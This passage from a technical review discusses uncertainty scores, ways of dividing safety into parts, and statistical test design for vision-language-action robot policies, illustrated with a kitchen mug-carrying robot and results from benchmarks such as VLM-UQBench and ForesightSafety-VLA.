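| Demonstrators pass the bottle on both sides instead of one | Rises | Level | Level |
| Two-handled mugs become rare, both in training and in use | Level | Rises for these mugs | Level |
| A purple tablecloth appears during use, and every plausible policy copes | Level | Level | Rises |

Existing scores will work poorly in some of these cells. When two-handled mugs become rare in training, the nearest recording of one will often be further away, so a distance score may rise even though training and use still match. With a laptop instead of the tablecloth, epistemic uncertainty should rise too, because the demonstrations don't determine what to do. A tester therefore has to choose changes that affect the other causes as little as possible.

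In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide part of such a test for the vision-language models that most VLA policies are built on. They selected photographs and questions from blind users and sorted them into clear cases, poor images, unclear questions, and mismatches such as a question that could refer to several objects. They then tested whether uncertainty scores were higher for each type of problem than for the clear cases.

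Semantic entropy, one of the scores, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures the spread over the groups. For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its AUROC was 0.85 for poor images, 0.89 for unclear questions and 0.80 for mismatches. It is useful for detecting problems in general, but it rises for all three causes, so a high value doesn't show whether to retake the photograph or rephrase the question. BICR, a score that learns from labelled examples, reached 0.90 for poor images and 0.89 for unclear questions but only 0.54 for mismatches. It can't distinguish a poor image from an unclear question either.

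A score can also respond to something other than uncertainty. For Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone identified poor images with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer 71% of questions about poor images and 3% of those about clear ones, so length partly reflected refusals. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best score based on sampled answers reached 0.67. Rollout length causes a similar problem in robot tests.

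Wang and colleagues also edited clear cases. The scores rose by more than sampling noise in 117 of 168 tests with altered images, 61 of 120 with altered questions and 16 of 40 with mismatches. The poor result for mismatches may be due to weak edits, which a language model wrote and no person checked. When they edited questions about simple synthetic scenes so that several objects definitely fitted the description, sampled uncertainty did rise.

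A score that responds to the cause of uncertainty can still be a poor predictor of errors. In the synthetic scenes, the change in a score after an edit had a median AUROC of only 0.60 for distinguishing new errors from answers that stayed correct. The score of the edited input did somewhat better, at 0.69.

VLM-UQBench covers only uncertainty in the input, so it has no test in which the amount of training data changes. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether the scores could identify which type of problem was present. The single-input heads of Keller and colleagues come closer to doing this for robots, but they show which input is unusual, not the kind of uncertainty it causes.

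A score that hasn't passed these checks can still support a safety argument if its name describes what it measures. For TRIAGE, that name could be "distance from normal readings". A tester can report how often this distance rises before a failure and whether the chosen response prevents the failure. The argument then depends on those measured rates, not on whether the uncertainty is aleatoric.

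## How safety is divided into parts, and which uncertainty threatens which part

In most tests of uncertainty scores, a kitchen robot that delivers the mug but burns someone on the way would still count as successful. Anyone making a safety argument therefore has to specify which harms it covers.

"Safety decomposition" can mean several things. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks and defences by whether they occur during training or operation. For accidents without an attacker, it is more useful to divide safety by the kind of requirement the robot breaks, the outcome of each rollout, or how much each kind of situation adds to the probability of harm.

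### Action, decision and human-centred safety

Kim and colleagues (2026), who argue for modular safety guardrails, divide safety by kind of requirement. One kind, action safety, covers physical limits, such as those on collisions, joint range and contact force. An engineer can usually write these limits as numbers and check them without knowing the task.

Decision safety means that the robot's behaviour suits the meaning and context of the task. For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or pour coffee too fast. Human-centred safety means that the robot acts as people intend and expect, and that they find it predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time.

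A robot can satisfy one safety requirement and break another. The mug robot could avoid every collision and still set the mug down on a hot hob. It could also take the right mug to the right place but swing towards the person at the counter so suddenly that she jumps back. Kim and colleagues point out that a program that checks only physical limits can't detect the danger in handing over a knife, while one that interprets the scene may be too slow to prevent a collision.

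The parts overlap. Taking the wrong mug is a human-centred failure because it goes against the owner's intent, but Kim and colleagues say that ambiguous intent also affects decision safety. A limit on pouring speed is a number, like any physical limit, but the right number depends on what is in the jug.

They also describe a hypothetical robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. They would instead have the robot slow down, choose a different place for the pan and stay 1.0 metre from the child, although 0.3 metres would be enough to avoid a collision. The physical limit depends on knowing that the pan is hot, so an engineer who designed the action and decision checks separately might keep the limit at 0.3 metres.

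### Safe and unsafe success

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides safety by outcome. For each simulated rollout, it records whether the robot finished the task and whether the robot ever broke a hard safety limit. This gives four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. It is a safe failure if the mug robot stops in front of the bottle and gives up, and an unsafe success if it bumps into the person and then delivers the mug.

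The benchmark has 66 scenarios, which Lyu and colleagues made from existing simulated tasks. They added hazards such as hot cookware, tightened limits on force and clearance, and required some steps to happen in a fixed order. They list 13 safety categories in three families:

| Family | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Force or torque, heat or energy, spatial boundaries, distance between the robot's two arms, order of steps |
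| Instruction | Unsafe, contradictory, ambiguous, or hijacked by added text |
| Vision | Lighting and material, viewpoint, occlusion, adversarial patch |

The five physical categories describe what goes wrong, while the other eight describe possible causes. If the robot touches a hot pan because a box hides it, the accident belongs to both "heat" and "occlusion". Adding up the accidents in all 13 categories would therefore count some of them twice. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by measuring violations only in the physical categories. They apply the instruction and vision problems to the same 66 scenarios.

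For each physical hazard $k$ in a scenario, a safety score $q_k(s_t)$ measures the remaining margin in state $s_t$, such as the current clearance minus the minimum clearance. The robot breaks the hard limit when the score is below 0. Between 0 and a threshold $\epsilon_k$, it is in a warning zone. The cost at each step depends on how far the score has dropped below the threshold:

$$c_k(s_t) = g_k\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big),$$

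where $g_k$ is a function that never decreases, so deeper intrusions cost at least as much as shallow ones. The cumulative cost (CC) is the weighted sum over all steps and hazards. The risk exposure time (RET) is the number of steps at which at least one score is below its threshold:

$$\text{CC} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, c_k(s_t), \qquad \text{RET} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists k:\ q_k(s_t) < \epsilon_k\big].$$

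Suppose the mug robot must stay at least 10 cm from the person, the warning zone extends another 5 cm, and both $g_k$ and the weight leave the numbers unchanged. The two routes below have similar costs but differ in the other measures:

| Clearance at five steps (cm) | Cost | Steps at risk | Hard limit broken? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 20, 14, 12, 14, 20 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 20, 20, 9, 20, 20 | 6 | 1 | Yes |

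If the robot delivers the mug in both rollouts, the first is a safe success and the second is an unsafe success, even though the robot spent three times as long near the person in the first.

Lyu and colleagues report outcomes for four policies, with 50 rollouts for each combination of policy, task and setting. The first four columns give percentages of all rollouts:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Share of successes that were unsafe |
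|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 12.5% |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 25.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 29.4% |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 37.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded more often than ACT and was also safer, breaking a hard limit in 21% of its rollouts compared with 49% for ACT. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends heavily on how well a policy perceives the scene and controls the arm. This is plausible, but a comparison of four policies with different designs and training can't establish that making a given policy more capable would make it safer.

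The table also shows that a monitor that predicts task failure would miss some violations. OpenVLA-OFT broke a limit in 21% of its rollouts, and in 6% of its rollouts it broke a limit but still completed the task. Even a perfect detector of task failures would therefore have missed about 29% of the rollouts with a violation.

Heat hazards were the hardest of the five physical categories, and ordering constraints were the easiest. ACT's safe success rate was 12% with heat hazards and 27% with ordering constraints, compared with 35% and 47% for OpenVLA-OFT. Heat hazards are probably harder because the robot must judge distances precisely around a hot object.

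In one rollout, the robot lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the time inside at least one warning or violation zone. It was too close to a spatial boundary for about 60% of the rollout and to a heat source for about 40%, often at the same time. It broke the boundary's hard limit only briefly, so a list of violations would have missed most of the exposure.

These tests use a simulated tabletop without people, and the "distance" category concerns the robot's own two arms. The results therefore mainly measure action safety. They also measure some decision safety, through the order of steps, but not whether a person nearby would find the robot predictable.

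### The harm rate as a sum over situations

To estimate how often a robot will cause harm in a home, a tester also has to know how often each situation occurs there. For this, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the operational profile, a standard tool in software reliability that describes how people will use a program. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022) applies it to robots and defines it as a probability density over all possible inputs.

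Suppose we divide all situations into groups so that each situation belongs to exactly one. If group $s$ has probability $p(s)$ and the robot causes harm in a share $h(s)$ of its attempts there, the overall harm rate is

$$H = \sum_s p(s)\, h(s).$$

The following numbers are invented:

| Situations | Share of attempts | Harm rate | Contribution to total | Share of all harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
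| Familiar | 95% | 1% | 0.95% | 39% |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | 30% | 1.50% | 61% |
| All | 100% | | 2.45% | 100% |

Most of the harm comes from the one attempt in 20 that takes place in an unfamiliar scene. A tester who used only familiar scenes would report a harm rate of 1%, less than half the true rate. Halving the harm rate in familiar scenes would lower the overall rate to about 2.0%, while halving it in unfamiliar scenes would lower it to 1.7%. If the household moved and unfamiliar scenes became twice as common, the overall rate would rise to 3.9% without any change to the policy.

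The sum counts a small spill and a serious burn equally. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) accounts for severity by setting a maximum rate for each level of harm, per hour of vehicle use. These limits apply to each functional scenario, which is a broad description such as "the robot carries a drink past a person". A concrete scenario specifies every detail, such as where the person is and how fast she moves.

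Suppose a robot carries a drink past a person twice a day. On 90% of trips she stands still and the chance of a spill on her is 0.1%, while on the other 10% she moves and the chance is 5%. The overall chance of a spill on her per trip is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, or about one spill every 85 days. A developer could compare that rate with the limit for minor burns. However, limiting the rate in each scenario doesn't limit the total rate of harm, because a robot that faces 100 such scenarios could stay under every limit and still cause harm almost daily.

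### Why aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can't divide the sum

A threshold on distance from the training data separates familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. Wherever the threshold is set, each scene falls in exactly one group, so the two groups' contributions add up to the total.

A scene can have both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that, out of 100 scenes, 30 have high aleatoric uncertainty and 20 have high epistemic uncertainty, including 10 that have both. The two groups cover 40 different scenes, and adding up the harm in each group counts any harm in the 10 shared scenes twice. The robot can also cause harm in the other 60 scenes, where neither uncertainty is high.

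A tester could avoid double counting by sorting scenes into four groups, according to whether each of the two kinds of uncertainty is high or low. The harm rates would then add up correctly. But if the robot spilled coffee in a scene where both kinds were high, the tester still couldn't tell from the sum which one caused the spill.

Some engineers use a classification that Kläs and Vollmer proposed in 2018 for software that learns from data. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) summarises its three sources of uncertainty. Model fit is the error that remains under good conditions. Data quality is the additional error from poor inputs, such as blurred images. Scope compliance is the likelihood that the current situation lies within the intended use. The three form layers, with model fit at the centre.

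Suppose the mug robot drops 2 of 100 mugs in good light and 6 of 100 when steam covers the lens. Of the 6% failure rate in steam, two percentage points come from model fit and four from data quality. If someone takes the robot to a workshop, neither failure rate applies, because the robot is outside its scope. Kläs gives the example of a program that recognises German traffic signs but is used on American roads. He adds that the scope can go out of date, since Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017.

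These sources match the three kinds of uncertainty only roughly. Scope compliance is close to distributional uncertainty. Poor data quality is aleatoric if training had the same noise, but it can be a distribution shift if the noise is new. Model fit has both an aleatoric and an epistemic part, because it combines randomness with the effects of limited data.

The classification is practical because engineers can measure its parts with different tools. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a program that runs alongside a model, estimates the uncertainty from data quality and from scope compliance separately, and then combines the two estimates. For traffic signs, the program could use the vehicle's GPS position to check scope. Kläs's reason for using a separate program is that training tends to discard information that an image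 has low resolution, because it doesn't help a network recognise the object. That information is still useful for estimating the chance of an error.

Kläs also stresses that test results justify statistical guarantees only within the intended scope. In the invented example, the 30% harm rate is therefore the number a developer is least likely to know. If 5% of attempts fall outside the scope, with an unknown harm rate between 0 and 100%, the total harm rate could be anywhere from 0.95% to 5.95%.

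### Nine links between uncertainty and safety

No standard assigns the three kinds of uncertainty to the three kinds of safety requirement. Kim and colleagues come closest, arguing that epistemic unreliability in perception and reasoning mainly threatens decision safety, while physical limits and modelling mismatch threaten action safety. They also link disturbances and unexpected contacts to action safety, and link ambiguous intent and changing preferences to both human-centred safety and decision safety.

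The table gives one failure of the mug robot for each combination of a kind of uncertainty and a part of safety. "Stated" means that Kim and colleagues link the two. "Cause stated" means that they link the cause of the failure to that part of safety, but the kind of uncertainty assigned to the cause is inferred. "Inferred" means that the whole link is an inference.

| | Action safety | Decision safety | Human-centred safety |
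|---|---|---|---|
| **Aleatoric** | The mug slips from a practised grip and hits the bottle. *(Cause stated)* | "The mug" could mean either of two, and the robot picks up the one full of hot coffee. *(Cause stated)* | The robot guesses wrong and takes away the mug that a guest is still using. *(Cause stated)* |
| **Epistemic** | Few demonstrations include thin china, and the gripper cracks a cup. *(Inferred)* | The demonstrations don't show whether a hob counts as a free surface, and the robot puts the mug on a hot one. *(Stated)* | The demonstrations don't settle who goes first, and the arm sets off just as the person reaches across. *(Inferred)* |
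| **Distributional** | The gripper pads have worn smooth, and the mug falls. *(Cause stated)* | A laptop lies on the usual route, and the robot carries a full mug over it. *(Stated)* | The household now wants the robot to wait until people have left the counter, but it keeps its old habit. *(Cause stated)* |

Both links marked "stated" come from one passage, in which Kim and colleagues discuss epistemic unreliability under distribution shift without separating epistemic from distributional uncertainty. Modelling mismatch could also go in either row. If a mug falls because the pads have worn since training, the failure is distributional, but the same fall would be epistemic if the developers had never measured how slippery a glazed mug is.

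Kim and colleagues argue for these links but don't measure how often each leads to an accident. Their main division fits some robots better than others. If a foundation model only plans the steps and a conventional controller moves the arm, an error from the model's lack of knowledge affects the decision first, and the controller can still prevent a collision. A VLA policy such as π0.5 produces both the decision and the movement, with no collision detection afterwards, so the same error can directly cause a physical accident.

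Some results from Lyu and colleagues support the claim that a distribution shift in the images can threaten action safety directly. In ten of their scenarios, they changed the lighting, the appearance of objects or the viewpoint in the camera images, but kept the simulated physics the same. The policies accumulated more physical safety cost even before their rate of safe success collapsed.

Changing the layout lowered safety the most, but this is weaker evidence about the effect of uncertainty, because the new layouts also had more hazards and less room. Even a policy with no uncertainty might have been less safe in them. Ordinary changes of wording had little effect. Safety dropped sharply only at the two highest levels of language change, which included ambiguous requests, unsafe requests and injected commands, so the drop can't be attributed to ambiguity alone.

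### One accident in several cells

An accident often involves more than one of these links. Suppose a guest's white mug, full of hot coffee, stands next to an empty blue one, and the owner says "put the mug by the sink". The policy can't know which mug she means and picks up the white one. This ambiguity is aleatoric uncertainty, and it affects human-centred safety because the guest still wants his coffee.

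The guest is sitting where nobody sat in the demonstrations, and the arm takes its usual route close behind him. This part of the accident has a distributional cause and is a failure of decision safety. The white mug also has two handles, which few demonstrations include, so the policy grips it badly and it tilts. This part has an epistemic cause and is a failure of action safety. The coffee burns the guest, but the robot still sets the mug down by the sink, so the rollout is what Lyu and colleagues call an unsafe success.

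Harm often can't be divided among causes, though it can be divided among groups of situations, because one accident may need several causes at once. Suppose the robot picks the white mug with probability 50%, then passes close to the guest with probability 40%, and then tilts the mug with probability 10%. The probability of a burn is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%. Asking which mug the owner meant, taking a wider route, or gripping the mug properly would each prevent 100% of these burns, so the three causes' shares of the harm add up to 300%.

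Timing also matters, because the policy's uncertainty about the instruction can disappear from its scores as soon as the arm moves towards the white mug, long before the coffee reaches the guest.

### Confident failures

Some accidents are confident failures, which happen while every uncertainty score the robot computes stays low. Whether a failure is confident depends on which scores those are, so confident failures don't come from a fourth kind of uncertainty. If the robot with the laptop in its path also measured distance from the training data, that score might be high, and the same accident would no longer be a confident failure.

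Averaging a score over the whole rollout can also hide the short entropy spikes that Tang and colleagues found in failures.

*CalVLA* (2026) suggests that policies can fail confidently because imitation doesn't explicitly teach them whether their own behaviour will succeed. If the gripper closes on empty air beside the mug's handle, the policy may still continue towards the sink, assigning high probability to every action token. *CalVLA* therefore trains the policy on the outcomes of its attempts as well, so that those probabilities also reflect its chance of success.

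Low scores can have several other causes:

| Failure | Why the scores stay low | What might reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The arm carries a mug over a laptop | All ensemble members learned the same route | Distance from the training data |
| A practised grip slips | The action is certain and only its result is random | A record of how often the grip slips |
| A full mug spills | The camera can't see what is in the mug | A weight or temperature sensor |
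| The robot carries hot drinks close behind people | The demonstrators regularly did so | A rule against it |

A better uncertainty score would help with the laptop, but probably not with the other three, which need different measurements or a different requirement.

In *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, Barak Or (2026) defines a related concept, the silent failure, in which a system approves an action although the true state of the world makes it unsafe, or although the evidence isn't good enough to approve it. In his example, a warehouse robot driving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres of free space: 0.30 to react, 0.45 to brake and 0.20 as a margin. An obstacle blocks its view, so it can rely on only 0.8 metres, but an out-of-date map shows a clear aisle and the robot drives on.

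If the aisle happens to be empty, this is still a silent failure under Or's definition, because the robot had no good reason to proceed. It isn't a confident failure, because nothing went wrong. A robot might also have a high uncertainty score and still have permission to act, so an accident could be silent without being confident. Or's formal argument also separates confidence from safety, since an action's high probability under the policy doesn't imply that it should be allowed.

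### Wrong or missing requirements and ISO 21448

The robot that carries hot drinks behind people may be doing what its developers trained it to do. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a road safety standard for hazards of this type, in which every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. It distinguishes insufficiency of specification, where the description of what the system should do is wrong or incomplete, from performance insufficiency, where the system's technical abilities fall short.

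The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate abuse, cyberattacks, and hardware and software faults (another standard covers the faults). It applies only to road vehicles, so a kitchen robot manufacturer can use its ideas but can't claim that its robots are within the standard's scope.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between the two causes with an automated car driving behind a truck that has sheets of ice on its roof. If the car's sensors can barely detect the ice, the car has a performance insufficiency and may follow too closely. If its developers specified a poor manoeuvre for avoiding falling loads, it has an insufficiency of specification. Putze and colleagues note that dangerous behaviour is often an omission, such as failing to increase the distance to the truck.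 The mug robot's equivalent would be failing to wait for someone to move away.

They also criticise the standard's terms. The standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions depend on that term, and the obvious ways to define it would be circular. Its definition of harm, taken from the older standard on faults, includes only injury to people, so spilling coffee on someone's laptop doesn't count as harm.

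### Known to the engineers or familiar to the policy

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list. Their numbers are in brackets, with examples from the kitchen:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An empty mug on an empty counter (area 1) | A bottle in the path, which the robot has knocked over in tests (area 2) |
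| **Unknown** | A purple tablecloth that nobody thought to test (area 4) | An open laptop on the usual route, which nobody thought of (area 3) |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) applies these areas to autonomous systems in general, including robots. It describes verification as finding the conditions under which a known hazard becomes safe, and validation as searching for hazards that engineers haven't yet tested. For this purpose, the framework has language models propose unusual scenarios and simulate them.

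"Known" in this table refers to the engineers' knowledge, while "familiar" refers to the policy's training data. Engineers may have listed the laptop as a hazard even though no demonstration includes one, so the hazard is known but the scene is unfamiliar. If many demonstrators carried hot drinks close behind people and nobody noticed the danger, the scene is familiar but its hazard is unknown.

Finding a hazard moves it from area 3 (unknown and unsafe) to area 2 (known and unsafe), but the robot remains just as dangerous until someone changes its behaviour or restricts its use. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, the standard requires proof that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting unknown, unsafe ones is low enough.

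The number of hazards in each area is therefore only part of the argument. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) reports that ISO 21448 also requires attention to how severe the harm is and how often it occurs. It adds that the condition triggering a failure may depend on the scenario. Suppose a laptop is on the counter in 10% of attempts and a person stands there in 20%. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 2% of attempts. If the laptop is there only when its owner is, they occur together in 10%, and an estimate that assumes independence gives one-fifth of the true rate.

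Safety requirements can also become wrong over time. Kim and colleagues argue that, for robots in open-ended settings, they change and are hard to write down in advance. Suppose a developer requires a robot's arm to stay at least 10 cm from people. That distance is enough when the arm carries an empty mug, but may be too close when the mug holds hot coffee. The robot could follow the rule perfectly and still burn someone, even if it had no uncertainty about anything it learned.

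The developers' uncertainty was epistemic, because they didn't know which rule was right and could have found out. But that uncertainty isn't in the policy's weights or outputs, so no score computed from the policy will measure it. Finding the mistake requires examining the rule itself, for example by asking what else the robot might carry.

### Tasks done as asked but harmfully

A robot can also cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) points out that tests of language models assess the request and the content of the answer, while a robot's safety also depends on the states its actions produce. For example, "Put the mug by the sink" is a harmless request in most kitchens, but following it is dangerous if the mug is dripping wet and the only free space by the sink is on top of a plugged-in toaster.

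The harm may also be part of the request, as in "throw me the mug", or come from text that an attacker adds to the instruction. In all these cases, the policy may interpret the words correctly, recognise every object and have been trained on many similar movements. Aleatoric, epistemic and distributional uncertainty about how to do the task can then all be low, even though nobody has checked whether the policy should do it.

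In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, 6–12% of all rollouts succeeded at the task but were unsafe, which shows that finishing the task and avoiding harm are separate results. The experiment compared outcomes and physical margins but didn't record the policies' uncertainty, so it can't show how many of those rollouts were confident. Some of the robots that broke a limit may have shown high uncertainty just beforehand, while others may have moved through the hazard as steadily as their demonstrators had moved when no hazard was present.

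## Tests before deployment: what each kind of uncertainty requires

Suppose a tester puts the mug at ten spots on the table and lets the robot try ten times from each. The robot delivers the mug in 90 of the 100 attempts. It might fail about once in ten attempts from every spot, perhaps because the mug sometimes slips. Or it might always succeed from nine of the spots and always fail from the tenth, perhaps because no demonstration showed a mug there.

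If each robot could notice a failure and retry once from the same spot, the first robot's success rate would rise to 99%, while the second's would stay at 90%. Demonstrations from the tenth spot might fix the second robot's failures but would probably do little for the first.

This difference shows up in the results for each spot, but not in the 90% total. If every attempt has a 10% chance of failure, about a third of the spots will show no failures in ten attempts, and the chance that a given spot fails all ten is one in ten billion. For both robots, the variance of a single outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. All of this variance is between repeats from the same spot for the first robot, and between spots for the second. Real policies fall in between. For example, Keller and colleagues found that 44% of the variance for a SmolVLA policy was between repeats.

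### Repeating, varying and perturbing

To measure how much outcomes vary by chance, the tester repeats a rollout with the same scene and instruction. A flow-matching policy draws random noise for each action chunk. If the tester fixes that noise and the outcomes still differ, the remaining randomness comes from the sensors, the contacts or the timing. Repeats add no information if the simulator is deterministic and the policy always returns the same action for the same input, because every rollout is identical.

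Repeating a test can fail to reveal that an instruction is ambiguous. Given a blue mug and a white mug, a policy that always takes the blue one when told to fetch "the mug" will score 100% if the tester counts the blue mug as correct and 0% if the tester counts the white one. To expose the ambiguity, the tester could toss a coin before each rollout to decide which mug is meant, without telling the robot. The success rate would then be about 50%, however consistently the policy behaves.

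The tester looks for gaps in what the policy has learned by varying the scene within the range that the training data were supposed to cover. If a gap covers 2% of the table, tests at ten random spots will miss it 82% of the time, and tests at 100 random spots will miss it 13% of the time. If the policy fails every time at one spot, the cause may be epistemic uncertainty, or the mug may be out of the arm's reach. The developers can check by adding demonstrations from nearby spots and retraining. If the failures stop, missing data were probably the cause.

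To measure sensitivity to distribution shift, the tester changes one input at a time, as LIBERO-Plus does. Running each scene both with and without the change helps. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses the same kind of paired comparison for robot policies, where scenarios in which both policies succeed or both fail add nothing to the difference between them.

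Suppose the robot succeeds from 90 of 100 spots on the bare table and from 80 of the same spots with a purple tablecloth. It fails at 12 spots only with the tablecloth and at 2 only without it. The success rate drops by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6 points. If the tester had used different spots for the two conditions, the standard error would have been 5.0 points. Pairing the tests by spot helps only if some failures are reproducible. If the robot failed at random, with the same probability at every spot, the paired comparison would also have a standard error of 5.0 points.

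A small test can easily miss a real effect, so a drop that could be due to chance doesn't show that the tablecloth is harmless. In the robot-team study, a policy therefore passes only if the lower confidence bound on the difference is no worse than −5 percentage points. Even if the two rollouts in every pair had the same result, a tester would need at least 59 pairs to meet this standard at 95% confidence.

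Testing one change at a time can't reveal failures that need two changes at once, such as steam on the lens and a dark mug. Seven changes form 21 pairs, so a tester will usually have to choose the pairs that seem most dangerous. Some changes also make a task physically harder, which could explain why the policy fails. That explanation is unlikely if a person steering the same arm does equally well with and without the change.

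### A test plan for the mug robot

Ten attempts from each of ten spots are good for telling random failures from reproducible ones, but they can give a poor estimate of the overall success rate. If failures are fully reproducible, the 100 rollouts contain only ten independent results, one per spot. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports success rates from ten trials and gives a 95% interval of 60% to 98% for nine successes. The same formula gives 83% to 94% for 90 successes in 100 independent trials.

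It is therefore more efficient to try many spots once and then repeat only where something went wrong:

| Stage | What the tester does | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Vary | Tries 100 randomly chosen spots once each | The overall success rate and a list of suspicious spots |
| Repeat | Tries each failed spot five more times | Whether the failure was random or reproducible |
| Perturb | Tries the same 100 spots with one change, such as a tablecloth | How much that change lowers success |
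| Confirm | Tries 300 new spots after any retraining | An upper bound on the final policy's failure rate |

With ten failed spots, the second stage takes 50 rollouts. If a failure was random and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, all five repeats will succeed 59% of the time and all five will fail once in 100,000 times. The tester should leave the original failure out of the estimate for that spot, because it was the reason for retesting there. The first stage will miss half of the spots where the robot fails half the time.

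Developers need to run the last stage of testing at new spots. If they add demonstrations from the spots where the policy failed and retest it there, they learn whether it can now handle those spots, but not whether similar gaps remain elsewhere.

In every rollout, the tester should also record whether the robot broke a safety limit, since Lyu and colleagues found many violations in successful rollouts.

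### What a test without failures can show

Suppose the robot completes $n$ rollouts without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the rollouts are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the true failure rate were above this bound, the tests would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. *REIN* (2026) applies the same formula to language models and calculates that, after 64 attempts without a correct answer, the chance of a correct answer on each attempt could still be as high as 4.57%.

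| Rollouts | Upper bound with no failure | Upper bound with one failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

When none of $n$ rollouts fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to $3/n$ for large $n$, so 300 clean rollouts give a bound of about 1%. A robot that fails at that rate and does 20 tasks a day will fail about once every five days, so this many rollouts may not be enough for a dangerous task. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean rollouts, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

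Real-robot studies are usually much smaller. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports ten real rollouts per method and task. One method succeeded in three of its ten rollouts on one task, which gives an interval of 11% to 60% for its success rate. *HAF-VLA* cautions against treating differences between such results as statistically significant.

Papers may calculate bounds differently. After 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate. This is the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval; the one-sided bound is 86.1%. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. For 50 clean rollouts, this lowers the upper bound on the failure rate from 5.8% to 5.7%.

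The survey also describes a study of confidence bounds for robot policies, in which a diffusion policy succeeded in 38 of 50 trials. The measured success rate was 76%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound was 64.1%. The study's method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the bound tighter than the standard exact one, though only slightly in this case, where the standard bound is about 64.0%.

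### Why the bound holds only for the tested mix

The formula assumes that each test rollout is drawn independently from the situations the robot will meet in use. Repeating the same spots breaks this assumption. If outcomes depend entirely on the spot, 100 rollouts without a failure from ten random spots support a bound of 25.9%, not 3.0%. *Physical AI* adds that trials may also be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously.

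An upper bound on the failure rate also applies only to the mix of situations tested. Suppose a tester runs 300 rollouts in the proportions found in one household, where someone stands at the counter in 5% of attempts. The robot never fails, so the upper bound for this household is 1.0%. But only 15 of the rollouts included a person, and no failures in 15 rollouts leaves an upper bound of 18% for attempts with someone at the counter. If guests arrive and someone is there half the time, the overall failure rate could be about 9%.

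If testers report a separate bound for each group of situations, the total can be recalculated when the proportions of those groups change, using the same sum as for the harm rate. Testers can also test rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur and give them less weight in the total, but weighting cannot account for situations that were missing from the test.

### Comparing two conditions with fewer rollouts

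Testing whether a change makes the robot less reliable requires comparing success rates before and after the change, and small differences take many trials to detect. According to *Physical AI*, a tester needs about 356 independent trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Checking the results after every rollout and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant raises the risk of a false positive, because each check is another opportunity for chance to produce one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) confirmed in simulations that a standard test designed for a fixed number of trials exceeds its permitted error rate when used this way.

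Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, a test that allows a check after every pair of rollouts. To test whether condition 1 is better than condition 0, it keeps a running measure of evidence $X$, which starts at 1 and changes according to

$$X_{n+1} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big)\,X_n ,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the two conditions' scores between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ sets how strongly one result counts. The test adjusts $\xi$ based on earlier results. At a permitted error rate of 5%, it stops when $X$ reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

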